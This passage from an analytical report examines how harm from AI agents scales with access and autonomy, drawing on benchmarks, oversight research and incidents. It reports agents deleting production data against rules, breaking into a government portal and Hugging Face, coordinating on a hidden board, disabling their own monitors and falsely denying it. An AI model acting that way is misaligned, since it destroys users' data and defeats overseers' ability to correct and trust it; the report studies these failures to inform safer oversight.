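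Temporary faults, such as a lost connection, made this more common. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool first in only five tasks, but switched to one after trying a single low-privilege tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in 35. When something goes wrong, an agent may therefore use a permission that it otherwise rarely uses. Here too, the chance of an error and the loss within reach, two terms in the formula for expected harm, can rise together.

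Convenience is part of the explanation too. *FORTIS* (2026) found that models preferred tools that needed fewer details. They also used bulk tools when they could have handled items one by one, and chose a higher-privilege tool when the ordinary one lacked an optional feature.

### Do more capable agents overstep more?

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that harm does jump when an agent is given more permissions. Its benchmark has 648 tasks in seven areas, each with a permitted way to finish and several tempting actions that go beyond what is permitted. In one task, a user asks for a meeting poll and the winning time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the poll correctly, but also sent calendar invitations that nobody had requested and listed them among its completed work.

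In 25,207 runs of 13 models, the share with an overstep ranged from 3% to 61% depending on the model. Models that completed more tasks also overstepped more often (correlation 0.858). The six models that completed more than 90% of tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs.

Part of this pattern arises because an agent that does very little has few chances to overstep. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest overstepping rate, 3%, but completed only 27% of tasks. The six most successful models differed little in ability, but their overstepping rates varied by 17 percentage points. Across all the data, successful runs were hardly more likely to contain an overstep than unsuccessful ones once Cao and colleagues controlled for model family and subject area. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between completion and overstepping across their 24 set-ups, although most set-ups completed a similar share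 of tasks. The evidence therefore doesn't show that making a given model more capable would make it overstep more.

The tasks didn't force agents to overstep, either. In 86% of them, at least one run completed the task without overstepping. But the high rates are weak evidence about everyday use, because Cao and colleagues designed the tasks to be tempting. They revised each task until agents overstepped in at least two of eight trial runs, and a person reviewed the tasks that still fell short. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the two models used in the trials, later had the highest rate, which may be partly because its runs helped select the tasks.

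Cao and colleagues call overstepping "persistent", meaning that it recurs when an agent repeats the same task. On tasks where they overstepped at least once, the three models that overstepped most did so in about 83% to 86% of runs on average. These figures don't measure whether an agent that starts to overstep continues within the same run.

The timing of oversteps is only weak evidence about whether they persist. Agents tended to collect too much data in the first half of a run, and to extend the task or use unauthorised tools later. But collecting too much data was only weakly correlated with the other kinds of overstep (0.11 to 0.15), so an early overstep poorly predicted a later one. To test persistence properly, researchers would have to plant oversteps, as they have with mistakes.

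### Does overstepping rise with access?

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues varied how much access an agent had. Both kept the unauthorised actions available throughout. This is a sensible way to test whether agents respect limits, but it can't show how overstepping changes as permissions increase. Measuring that change would require a dose-response test, in which the same agent attempts the same tasks with increasing access.

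*Lingering Authority* (2026) compares several ways of restricting coding agents. With full access, the agents broke a rule in every run. A fixed list of allowed tools reduced this to 82% of runs, and a coarse sandbox, which isolates the agent from part of the computer, to 86%. The tool list and sandbox helped so little because they couldn't distinguish justified file reads from unjustified ones. The paper's own system, which grants narrow permissions and can revoke them during a task, had no violations in 85 runs. This sharp drop is weak evidence of a threshold, because the four arrangements differ in kind as well as in the amount of access, and the test covered only 17 scenarios.

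*OverAct* (2026) comes closest to a dose-response test. It kept the requests the same and varied the number of available tools from 4 to 48. Its score for excessive use of access rose by smaller and smaller amounts up to 24 tools, then levelled off, with scores of 1.97 at 24 tools and 2.00 at 36. In this test, adding tools brought no sudden rise in overstepping.

Harm could still jump despite that result, because the score depends on how agents use their access, not on the cost of the damage. The software company's agent might overstep as often with 24 tools as with 25, but if the twenty-fifth can delete the backups, the worst overstep would cost fifty times as much.

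## What do real incidents show?

Real incidents involve real losses, which most experiments leave out, but they don't hold an agent's task fixed while varying its access, as an experiment can. The cases here concern damage and unauthorised access rather than failed tasks, and some of the agents were making good progress on their tasks when they overstepped. Four facts matter about each case: how quickly damage followed the error, what the agent could reach, which checkpoint was missing or ignored, and whether anyone could reverse the loss.

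### A deletion that took nine seconds

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is a first-hand account by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a problem with a credential. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token also gave full control of the account, including the power to delete production data.

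The deletion took nine seconds. Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too. The fictional software company whose agent found an administrator's password in an old script was in a similar position.

The deletion took nine seconds, but that excludes the time between the agent's error and the start of the deletion. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and it had to find a token before it could act on that guess. Someone watching might therefore have had more than nine seconds to step in, though Crane doesn't say how much more.

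Two safeguards could have prevented the loss. The agent's written rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but the agent ran one anyway. Railway's programming interface could have required confirmation, but it carried out the deletion immediately. According to Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a customer who deleted the same volume from the website's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since added the same delay to the programming interface.

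Crane at first believed that three months of data had been lost, because the newest usable backup was that old. On the Saturday morning after the deletion, the rental firms had no record of the drivers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On the Monday, Railway's chief executive told Crane that the data was back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

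PocketOS suffered about three days of disruption. If those backups hadn't existed, the same action by the agent would have permanently erased three months of its customers' records. The loss therefore depended heavily on a copy that the agent couldn't reach and that Crane didn't know about.

The two companies disagree about whether Railway offered narrower tokens. Crane says every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. By both accounts, the token allowed far more than the work required.

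### Agents told to wait

In July 2025, an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted live data during a trial by the investor Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reports that the data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent wrote afterwards that it had destroyed months of work in seconds. Lemkin had put the project under a "code and action freeze" and told the agent not to proceed without human approval.

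In February 2026, an agent deleted the email of Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, even though she had told it to wait for approval. Lemkin's agent disobeyed in a similar way but put far more at risk, because it had access to a company's live database rather than one person's mailbox.

Both users thought they had a checkpoint, but an instruction to wait works only if the agent follows it. These cases can't show how often such instructions fail, because nobody reports when an agent waits as told.

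Crane and Lemkin both published their agents' confessions, but these are limited evidence of why the agents acted as they did. A language model composes its explanation after the event, and the result may be a plausible story based on the record rather than the actual cause. When Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", it gave no reliable information about what had gone wrong. The PocketOS agent, however, quoted the rule it had broken, and Crane found the wording consistent with Cursor's published instructions, so the agent probably had the rule available when it acted against it.

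### A lost television season

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed its version of the reality show *The Challenge* because the finished edit had vanished a month before the premiere. Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company had given an AI agent access to the server that held the edit, and that the agent had deleted the whole project, destroying many hundreds of days of work (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). TV4 confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about AI being involved.

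TV4 then investigated and blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026) reports the broadcaster's denial, and Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) also treats the claim as disputed. The agent's part in the loss is only an allegation from anonymous sources.

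There is less dispute that the edit disappeared, the backup system failed, and the raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again. A person who deleted the edit by mistake would have caused the same loss as an agent. In either case, the failed backup turned an ordinary accident into months of repeated work.

### Breaches that went unnoticed

PocketOS discovered its loss almost immediately. OpenAI took weeks or months to discover many of its agents' breaches, most of which deleted nothing.

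On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released in parliament. The agent had no account or password for the portal, so this access would not have appeared in a list of the permissions OpenAI had given it. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records or deleted anything.

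OpenAI's security team reviewed "billions" of training and evaluation runs and had documented the breach by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, and staff there noticed the email the next day. Nobody can reverse the disclosure of non-public data, but the direct damage seems to have been small. The delay of almost twelve weeks in telling Services Australia may have added little to the damage, since OpenAI found no sign that the agent had kept its access.

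By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents that ignored instructions or acted without authorisation. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most occurred in May or June and that OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. In one case that OpenAI rated critical, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked its request. An automated grader that scored the agent's research didn't consistently flag the behaviour. In another case, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and, in June, made a payment from it to finish a task. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

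The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, took much longer to develop. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI's agents used a hidden message board throughout May and June to share ways of cheating on security tests, and eventually got onto the internet. Staff found the escape and cleaned up the affected system. Two days later, the agents escaped again without anyone noticing, and OpenAI shut them down only after they had broken into Hugging Face in July.

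The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Scientific American describes the breach as involving thousands of actions. OpenAI later said it had added monitoring that evaluates an agent's whole sequence of actions rather than each step alone. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard, took this to mean OpenAI had no such monitoring before.

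Agents have also removed checkpoints themselves. On 20 October, OpenAI reported two cases from internal coding work in which an agent weakened the monitoring meant to detect its misbehaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, but treated routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told its user that it hadn't removed the monitor. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

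Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't class the two monitoring cases among its most severe. That may be right about the immediate damage. But switching off a monitor makes it less likely that anyone will stop a later error, so the expected harm depends on what the agent, or the software it leaves behind, does next. Switching off the monitor also gives the agent more autonomy than anyone chose to grant.

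### Single actions or long runs?

Four of these cases compare as follows.

| Case | From error to damage | What the agent could reach | Missing or failed checkpoint | Could anyone reverse the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The deletion took nine seconds | Production data and nearby backups, through a token it found | Written rule ignored; no confirmation before deletion | Yes, after about three days, from separate backups |
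| TV4 (agent's role disputed) | Unknown | Allegedly the server with the finished edit | Backup system failed | Partly, by editing the raw footage again |
| Medicare portal | Apparently within about an hour | A government server, through a flaw it found | OpenAI noticed only weeks later | Nothing known to be deleted, but disclosure is permanent |
| Hugging Face | Weeks | 41 servers and private code, through access gained along the way | Staff missed the second escape | Nobody can recall copied code |

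Large losses have followed both single actions and long campaigns. The deletions at PocketOS and Replit happened far too fast for a weekly review to stop them. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had weeks to intervene, and a permanent shutdown after the first escape would probably have prevented the breach.

The agent's access explains the size of PocketOS's loss much better than the length of the run does. If PocketOS's token had controlled only web domains, the agent could have made the same decision after the same number of steps without deleting anything. A shorter run would have helped only if it had ended before the credential problem arose.

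The effects of running time and access are harder to separate in the Hugging Face case. The agents didn't start with access to Hugging Face's servers and needed time to obtain it. Running longer let them extend their reach and also gave them more chances to make ordinary mistakes. A limit on running time could therefore reduce the worst possible loss as well as the number of errors, at least for agents capable of breaking into other systems. Many agents were involved, so the case isn't a clean test of what happens when one agent runs for longer.

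Every large deletion has to involve wide access, because an agent can't destroy data it can't reach. Finding wide access in all the worst cases therefore doesn't show how often it leads to a large loss. Many companies may have left equally powerful tokens in forgotten files without an agent ever using one.

OpenAI's cases also don't represent ordinary use. The agent in the Medicare breach lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that the six cases published in September occurred during training or evaluation. Some of these agents were attempting security tests, which reward breaking into systems. An accounting agent with the same permissions would have far less reason to break in.

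### Why incident lists don't give a harm curve

Researchers and companies have begun to collect incidents, and it is tempting to count them by level of access or length of run. The trouble is that the number of reported cases is a product of three things:

reported cases = number of runs × chance of harm per run × chance that someone reports it

A list of reported incidents isn't enough to compare the risk per run, because the number of reports also depends on how many runs the agents made and how often people reported incidents. Suppose a list contains 10 incidents with agents that could change only test systems and 30 with agents that could change production systems. If both kinds of agent made the same number of runs and people reported their incidents equally often, production access tripled the risk. If the number of runs was the same but people were three times as likely to report production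 incidents, the risk was the same for both. If there were also twice as many runs with production access, the risk per run was half as high with that access.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue from METR, shows how much incident counts depend on reporting. It contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. METR found 18 in its own evaluations, choosing those it considered most interesting, and took 24 from public documents. Two came anonymously from companies. Of the public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. That difference is probably due more to how much each company had published than to how badly its agents behaved.

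METR acknowledges these limits and says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose. It scores how far an agent exceeded its scope and how much it concealed, so even a complete catalogue couldn't show how financial losses change with autonomy. The catalogue also excludes costly mistakes by agents that were trying to follow their instructions.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security products for AI agents and benefits if the danger looks large. It also chose the cases itself, so the total is evidence that such accidents happen, but not of how common they are.

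Public databases can also misstate how much was lost. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, lists "significant data loss", and a report in the AI Incident Database gives the newest recoverable snapshot as three months old. Both match what Crane believed before Railway restored the data, so anyone who estimated losses from them would count a temporary loss as permanent. A database that relied on the first reports about TV4 might make a worse error and include an incident that no agent caused.

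Some serious cases are left off incident lists unless outsiders find them. Independent researchers documented more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had made to a German coding wiki. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this because it resembled incidents it had already shared. Researchers then traced agents to other sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher (Fortune, 2026). If a company leaves out incidents similar to ones it has already disclosed, its list can show which kinds occur but will understate how often the common kinds do.

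Reporting dates can also create an apparent jump. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026. Within about two weeks, Anthropic disclosed three cases of unauthorised access and Meta disclosed one, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). One of Anthropic's cases had gone undetected for months. A chart of incidents by publication date would show a sudden rise in the summer, partly because companies had started looking. OpenAI's cases cluster in May and June, which may be a real surge or may reflect which runs it searched most thoroughly.

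OpenAI's review of billions of runs comes closest to supplying the missing denominator for an incident rate. Dividing its 19 published cases by two billion runs would give about one case per 100 million runs, but that rate would mean very little because a single case can involve many agents, OpenAI left some cases out, and many of the runs may have been unable to affect anything outside the test. For a usable estimate, developers would have to publish the number of runs at each level of access and the loss from each run, even if it was small or zero.

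## How well do people catch an automated system's errors?

At PocketOS and Replit, nobody had a chance to stop the agent before it deleted the data. Adding a person at that point reduces expected harm only if the person notices that something is wrong and acts in time. Researchers have spent decades studying how often people do this with industrial control systems and aircraft, and have more recently studied it with AI agents. They have mostly measured missed errors and poor recoveries, not the resulting damage. In the working formula, their evidence concerns the chance that nobody stops an error.

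### Operators who lose the skill they need

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, then leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. An expert who has spent a long time only watching may perform like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which demands more skill than routine work.

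People who intervene also need to know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to intervene in an agent's run at step 300 gets no such preparation, and the latest step may not show which earlier decisions led to it.

Bainbridge cited research in which even highly motivated people couldn't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" for operators to judge a computer's decisions when the computer was installed because it makes better decisions than they do.

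Automation can also make a gradual failure look sudden. If a tank has a slow leak, an automatic controller may pump in more liquid to keep the level steady. The operator sees nothing wrong until the pump reaches its limit and the level drops. An agent that works around every small problem without reporting it could similarly hide a growing failure from its user until it can no longer compensate.

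Bainbridge drew on earlier studies and didn't measure how quickly skills fade or whether they collapse at some level of automation. But her argument implies that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at stepping in.

### The lumberjack effect

Later experiments compared different amounts of automation directly. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 such studies in a 2014 meta-analysis, which they describe in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). Its main finding was that more automation improves results while it works but makes them worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls.

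The meta-analysis divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, a machine might flag an abnormal symptom, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run an infusion pump. A system counted as more automated if it handled later stages or did more of the work within a stage. The table gives the average correlation between the amount of automation and each outcome, on a scale from −1 to +1.

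| Outcome | Studies | Correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people took over after a failure | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of what was happening | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

The trade-off was much stronger in the six studies that compared systems on both sides of the boundary between analysing information and choosing an action. In these studies, a higher degree of automation correlated with better performance while the automation worked (+0.68) and worse performance after it failed (−0.90). The proposed explanation is that people who choose actions themselves keep a better understanding of the situation, so they are more prepared to take over.

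An experiment with pilots fits this account. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when they decided whether to fire at a target the computer had found and identified than when the computer did everything.

### Is the boundary a real threshold?

The evidence is too thin to show that the boundary is a true threshold. If it were, a company could automate as much analysis as it liked, as long as people stayed involved in choosing actions. But the researchers found the boundary after they had collected their data, and only two of the six studies appear to have measured how people performed after a failure, so the correlation of −0.90 depends on very few experiments.

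The method also can't detect a sharp drop in performance, because the meta-analysis ranked the systems within each study and ignored how much they differed. Suppose that, as automation increases across three levels, people's scores after a failure are 90, 80 and 70 in one experiment and 90, 88 and 20 in another. If all the differences are statistically significant, both experiments have a correlation of −1, although only the second has a sharp drop.

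Other experiments found problems with different kinds of automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) found that people recovered worse from failures when the machine had been carrying out the actions, but were more aware of the situation when it chose between options for them. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) studied simulated air traffic control with software that highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict. When the highlighting failed along with the more advanced automation, people were worse at detecting the failure, apparently because they relied on the highlighting to direct their attention. Automation that only provides information can therefore weaken oversight too.

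It is also unclear whether the lumberjack effect applies to professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), point out that only four of the 18 studies used anyone other than students. Only one of those four, a study of air traffic controllers, tested how people took over after a failure, and it found that the amount of automation made no difference.

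Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported an experiment with licensed crews in a simulator of an entire nuclear plant. More automation improved the crews' awareness of the situation, and it didn't worsen their performance when something failed.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this wasn't a proper test. A valve in the plant had failed, but the researchers had varied the automation of a computer system that guided crews through procedures. Such a system, when working, may well help a crew deal with a broken valve. The study had only eight crews in each condition, and its awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew the values. The operators' own ratings also suggested that more automation left them less involved. Jamieson and Skraaning responded in *The Harder They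 Fall* (2020) and maintained their sceptical conclusion.

The objection about the valve is strong, because the supervisor of an AI agent has to notice when the agent itself is wrong. The objection means that the nuclear study doesn't refute the lumberjack effect, but it doesn't show that the effect holds for experts. Oversight plausibly gets worse at the boundary, but nobody has established that human performance drops suddenly there.

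Even if this threshold is real, most AI agents are already past it, since they both choose actions and carry them out. A user who approves an agent's proposals still leaves the choice of action to the agent. In the earlier shop example, oversight would drop when the owner switched from a program that lists overdue invoices to an agent that decides which customers to chase. Removing the approval step later wouldn't cross the same threshold.

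The older results may not carry over to agents. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) points out that those results come from trained operators doing well-defined work, whereas generative AI can take over all four stages for people who haven't been trained to supervise it.

### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic's case against requiring approval for every action is based on data it published in February 2026 about its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent asks for permission before it acts, but users can turn on full auto-approval. Newer users did so in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose gradually to more than 40% among those who had used the agent for 750 sessions.

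Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it for about ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets the higher rate as a sign that experienced users still watch the agent but step in only when necessary.

That is plausible, but not every interruption is a caught error. Users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks, and people who stay for 750 sessions may differ from those who leave early. The data don't include errors that nobody noticed, so they can't show whether oversight got better or worse.

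Anthropic also examined about a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. A person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes approving each step less practical. Agents also fail more often on difficult work, so people seem to be least involved where errors are most likely.

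Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of 100-step runs would still include at least one. In practice, irreversible actions probably cluster in certain jobs, so many runs would have none and some would have dozens. The figure also doesn't measure harm, since most emails to customers do none. It does suggest that a person could review every irreversible action without reviewing many actions, if there were a reliable way to identify them.

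The agent can also involve a person by asking a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Asking helps when the agent recognises that it is unsure, but the PocketOS agent acted on a guess instead.

### Why a 93% approval rate doesn't prove inattention

Claude Code's users accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and built auto mode partly to relieve it. The 93% figure alone doesn't show that users approve prompts without looking.

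A careful user might accept just as many prompts. Suppose two people each receive 1,000 prompts, 20 of which would allow something dangerous. One reads them all and rejects the 20 dangerous requests, along with 50 that are harmless but unnecessary. The other rejects 70 at random without reading any. Both have accepted 93%, but the careful person has stopped all 20 dangerous actions, while the other has probably stopped only one or two.

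Unless more than 7% of prompts were dangerous, the approval rate alone doesn't prove that people let dangerous actions through. Approval fatigue may still be common, and Bainbridge's account of operators who wrote down numbers without noticing them is a good reason to expect it. To measure it, researchers need to know which requests are dangerous and count how many of them people reject.

### Confident reviewers and silent defects

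In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect and passed the check. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions and that passing it didn't guarantee correct code.

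Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses, they still rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a manager would have learned almost nothing about which code was safe to use by asking them whether they were sure.

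In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed the defect, they did some checking beyond the required test, but the check was often too general to reveal the problem. In one task, the program had to total a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't necessarily show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

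Participants checked for risks specific to the task in 40 cases, and in 35 of these they produced evidence of the defect. In five of the 35, they did not recognise what the evidence meant, and in four they recognised the defect but did not successfully fix it. They fixed the other 26, and fixed two more defects in other ways. Participants therefore missed the most defects before they had any evidence, when they had to decide what might be wrong.

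Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The result for programming skill fits Bainbridge's argument that supervisors need the skills of the job they supervise. If using agents erodes those skills, people may become worse at catching errors. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one person said that relying on AI was making their coding rusty.

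Participants also took longer on tasks where they fixed the silent defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Some of the extra time may have been spent on the repair itself, so more time alone wouldn't necessarily improve detection. Successful participants also spent a larger share of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. How busy supervisors look may therefore be a poor measure of how well they catch errors.

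Feedback also seemed to help. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Outside an experiment, people get less of this feedback because nobody tells them about the silent errors they missed.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, but a single correct task may undo most of that extra caution. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. However, only six participants were in the group with a correct task in between, the tasks differed in difficulty, and overall, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one. Dissanayake and colleagues call the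 result suggestive.

The 61% miss rate shouldn't be applied to ordinary work. Success ranged from 8% to 75% by task, and the researchers had planted the defects. Some participants said they checked less because nothing important was at stake, so people might do better with real money or data at risk. But two thirds of the tasks contained a defect, and people whose agents are nearly always right may be less watchful, as Bainbridge predicted.

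In the earlier example of the shop's agent, a miss rate of 61% instead of 25% would raise expected harm from €20 to about €48 per run.

### Errors that users can't see

Experienced users of coding agents seem to know about this problem. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 of them, and 13 listed subtle bugs that pass review among their main concerns, while 12 worried about losing their understanding of their own code.

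Some faults are hard to see even when people inspect the finished product carefully. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), the operator could try out the software's visible behaviour before release, and this worked well. The clearest failures were in backups, monitoring and automatic recovery, which limit the damage from other errors. For these, the operator had to rely on evidence that software had produced.

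Errors can also occur long before their symptoms appear. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the median gap between the original error and the visible symptom was 67% of the run. A supervisor who looks only at the last few steps would often see the result of a bad decision but miss the decision itself. Reading the whole record would help, but it takes time, and more autonomous agents usually produce longer records.

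### Can a better agent make oversight worse?

If people check an agent less as it improves, they could miss enough errors to cancel the benefit. For example, if an agent's error rate falls from 4% of steps to 1%, but its user starts missing 80% of errors instead of 20%, uncaught errors still occur in 0.8% of steps.

If the agent's error rate fell below 0.8%, however, fewer errors would get through than before, even if the user stopped checking completely. Expected harm would also fall, as long as the average error did no more damage than before. So a large enough improvement in the agent outweighs any loss of attention, but a modest one may not.

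Nobody has measured this trade-off across AI agents of varying reliability. The lumberjack studies suggest that oversight gets worse with more automation, and the experiment with silent defects suggests that recent success may make people less vigilant. Neither shows at what level of reliability people stop checking an agent effectively.

### When requests arrive too fast

People can also miss errors because they have too much to review. Here simple mathematics does produce a threshold. Suppose that a reviewer can handle 30 requests an hour, or one every two minutes on average. If requests arrive at random and some take longer to review than others, queueing theory gives the average time from a request's arrival to a decision as

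1/(30 − requests per hour) hours

This assumes that the reviewer takes requests in order, never needs a break, and has review times that follow an exponential distribution.

| Requests per hour | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 15 | 4 minutes |
| 27 | 20 minutes |
| 29.5 | 2 hours |
| 30 or more | Grows without limit |

Requests sometimes wait even when the reviewer could handle more, because several may arrive close together. At 15 requests an hour, the reviewer has plenty of spare time to catch up, but at 29.5 there is almost none, so a small backlog can last for hours. At 30 or more, the average wait never stabilizes, because the backlog keeps growing as long as requests arrive at that rate.

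These are long-run averages, and a queue near the limit takes many working days to reach them. A reviewer who cleared the backlog every evening would see shorter waits. Well above the limit, a large backlog builds within a day. If 40 requests arrive every hour, the backlog grows by about ten an hour, and an eight-hour shift ends with about 80 requests waiting, which would take another two hours and 40 minutes to clear.

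A firm could cross the limit by adding one agent. If each agent sends five requests an hour to the same reviewer, the average time to a decision is four minutes with three agents, six minutes with four and 12 minutes with five. With six, it grows without bound. The sixth agent is no more error-prone than the others, and a test of that agent alone would show nothing unusual.

If the agents stop until they get an answer, a long queue mainly delays work, although that could be serious when the work is urgent. How the queue affects expected harm depends on what the firm and its reviewer do when it gets too long.

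Suppose that 1% of requests contain an error that would cost €200, and that a reviewer can examine 30 requests an hour and catches 90% of the errors in them. At 30 requests an hour, expected harm is €6 an hour. If the firm lets any further requests through without review, each one adds €2 instead of 20 cents, so expected harm at 40 requests is €26. Harm rises ten times as fast past the limit, but it doesn't jump. If the reviewer instead responds to the overload by approving everything without checking, expected harm jumps to €62 at 31 requests. The same overload can therefore make harm either rise faster or jump, depending on how people respond.

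A reviewer might also spend less time on each request. They could then handle more requests but would probably catch a smaller share of errors, so harm could rise gradually before any backlog appears. Anyone who tracked only waiting times would miss this rise and think the reviewer was efficient.

Firms can raise the limit by making each review easier. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) notes that users still check agents' work in tedious, manual ways, and proposes that agents present it in a form suited to the task, such as a rendered web page instead of its code. Firms can also send people fewer requests. Cursor reports that only about 7% of chats include an interruption when its automatic reviewer is on.

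A firm can estimate a reviewer's limit in advance from the number of requests and the time each one takes, which it can't do for the proposed boundary between analysing information and choosing actions. But the estimate has to use the time an effective review takes. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who missed silent defects worked at a pace of about ten tasks an hour, while those who fixed them worked at a pace of between five and six. Both figures include time spent working with the agent and making repairs, as well as reviewing. Still, a firm that set its reviewers' workload by the faster pace could overload anyone who tried to check properly.

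## Can errors spread suddenly when many agents are connected?

An overloaded reviewer lets through errors that agents make separately. When agents work together, one agent's error can also cause errors in others, which produces the clearest mathematical threshold in the subject.

### The branching model

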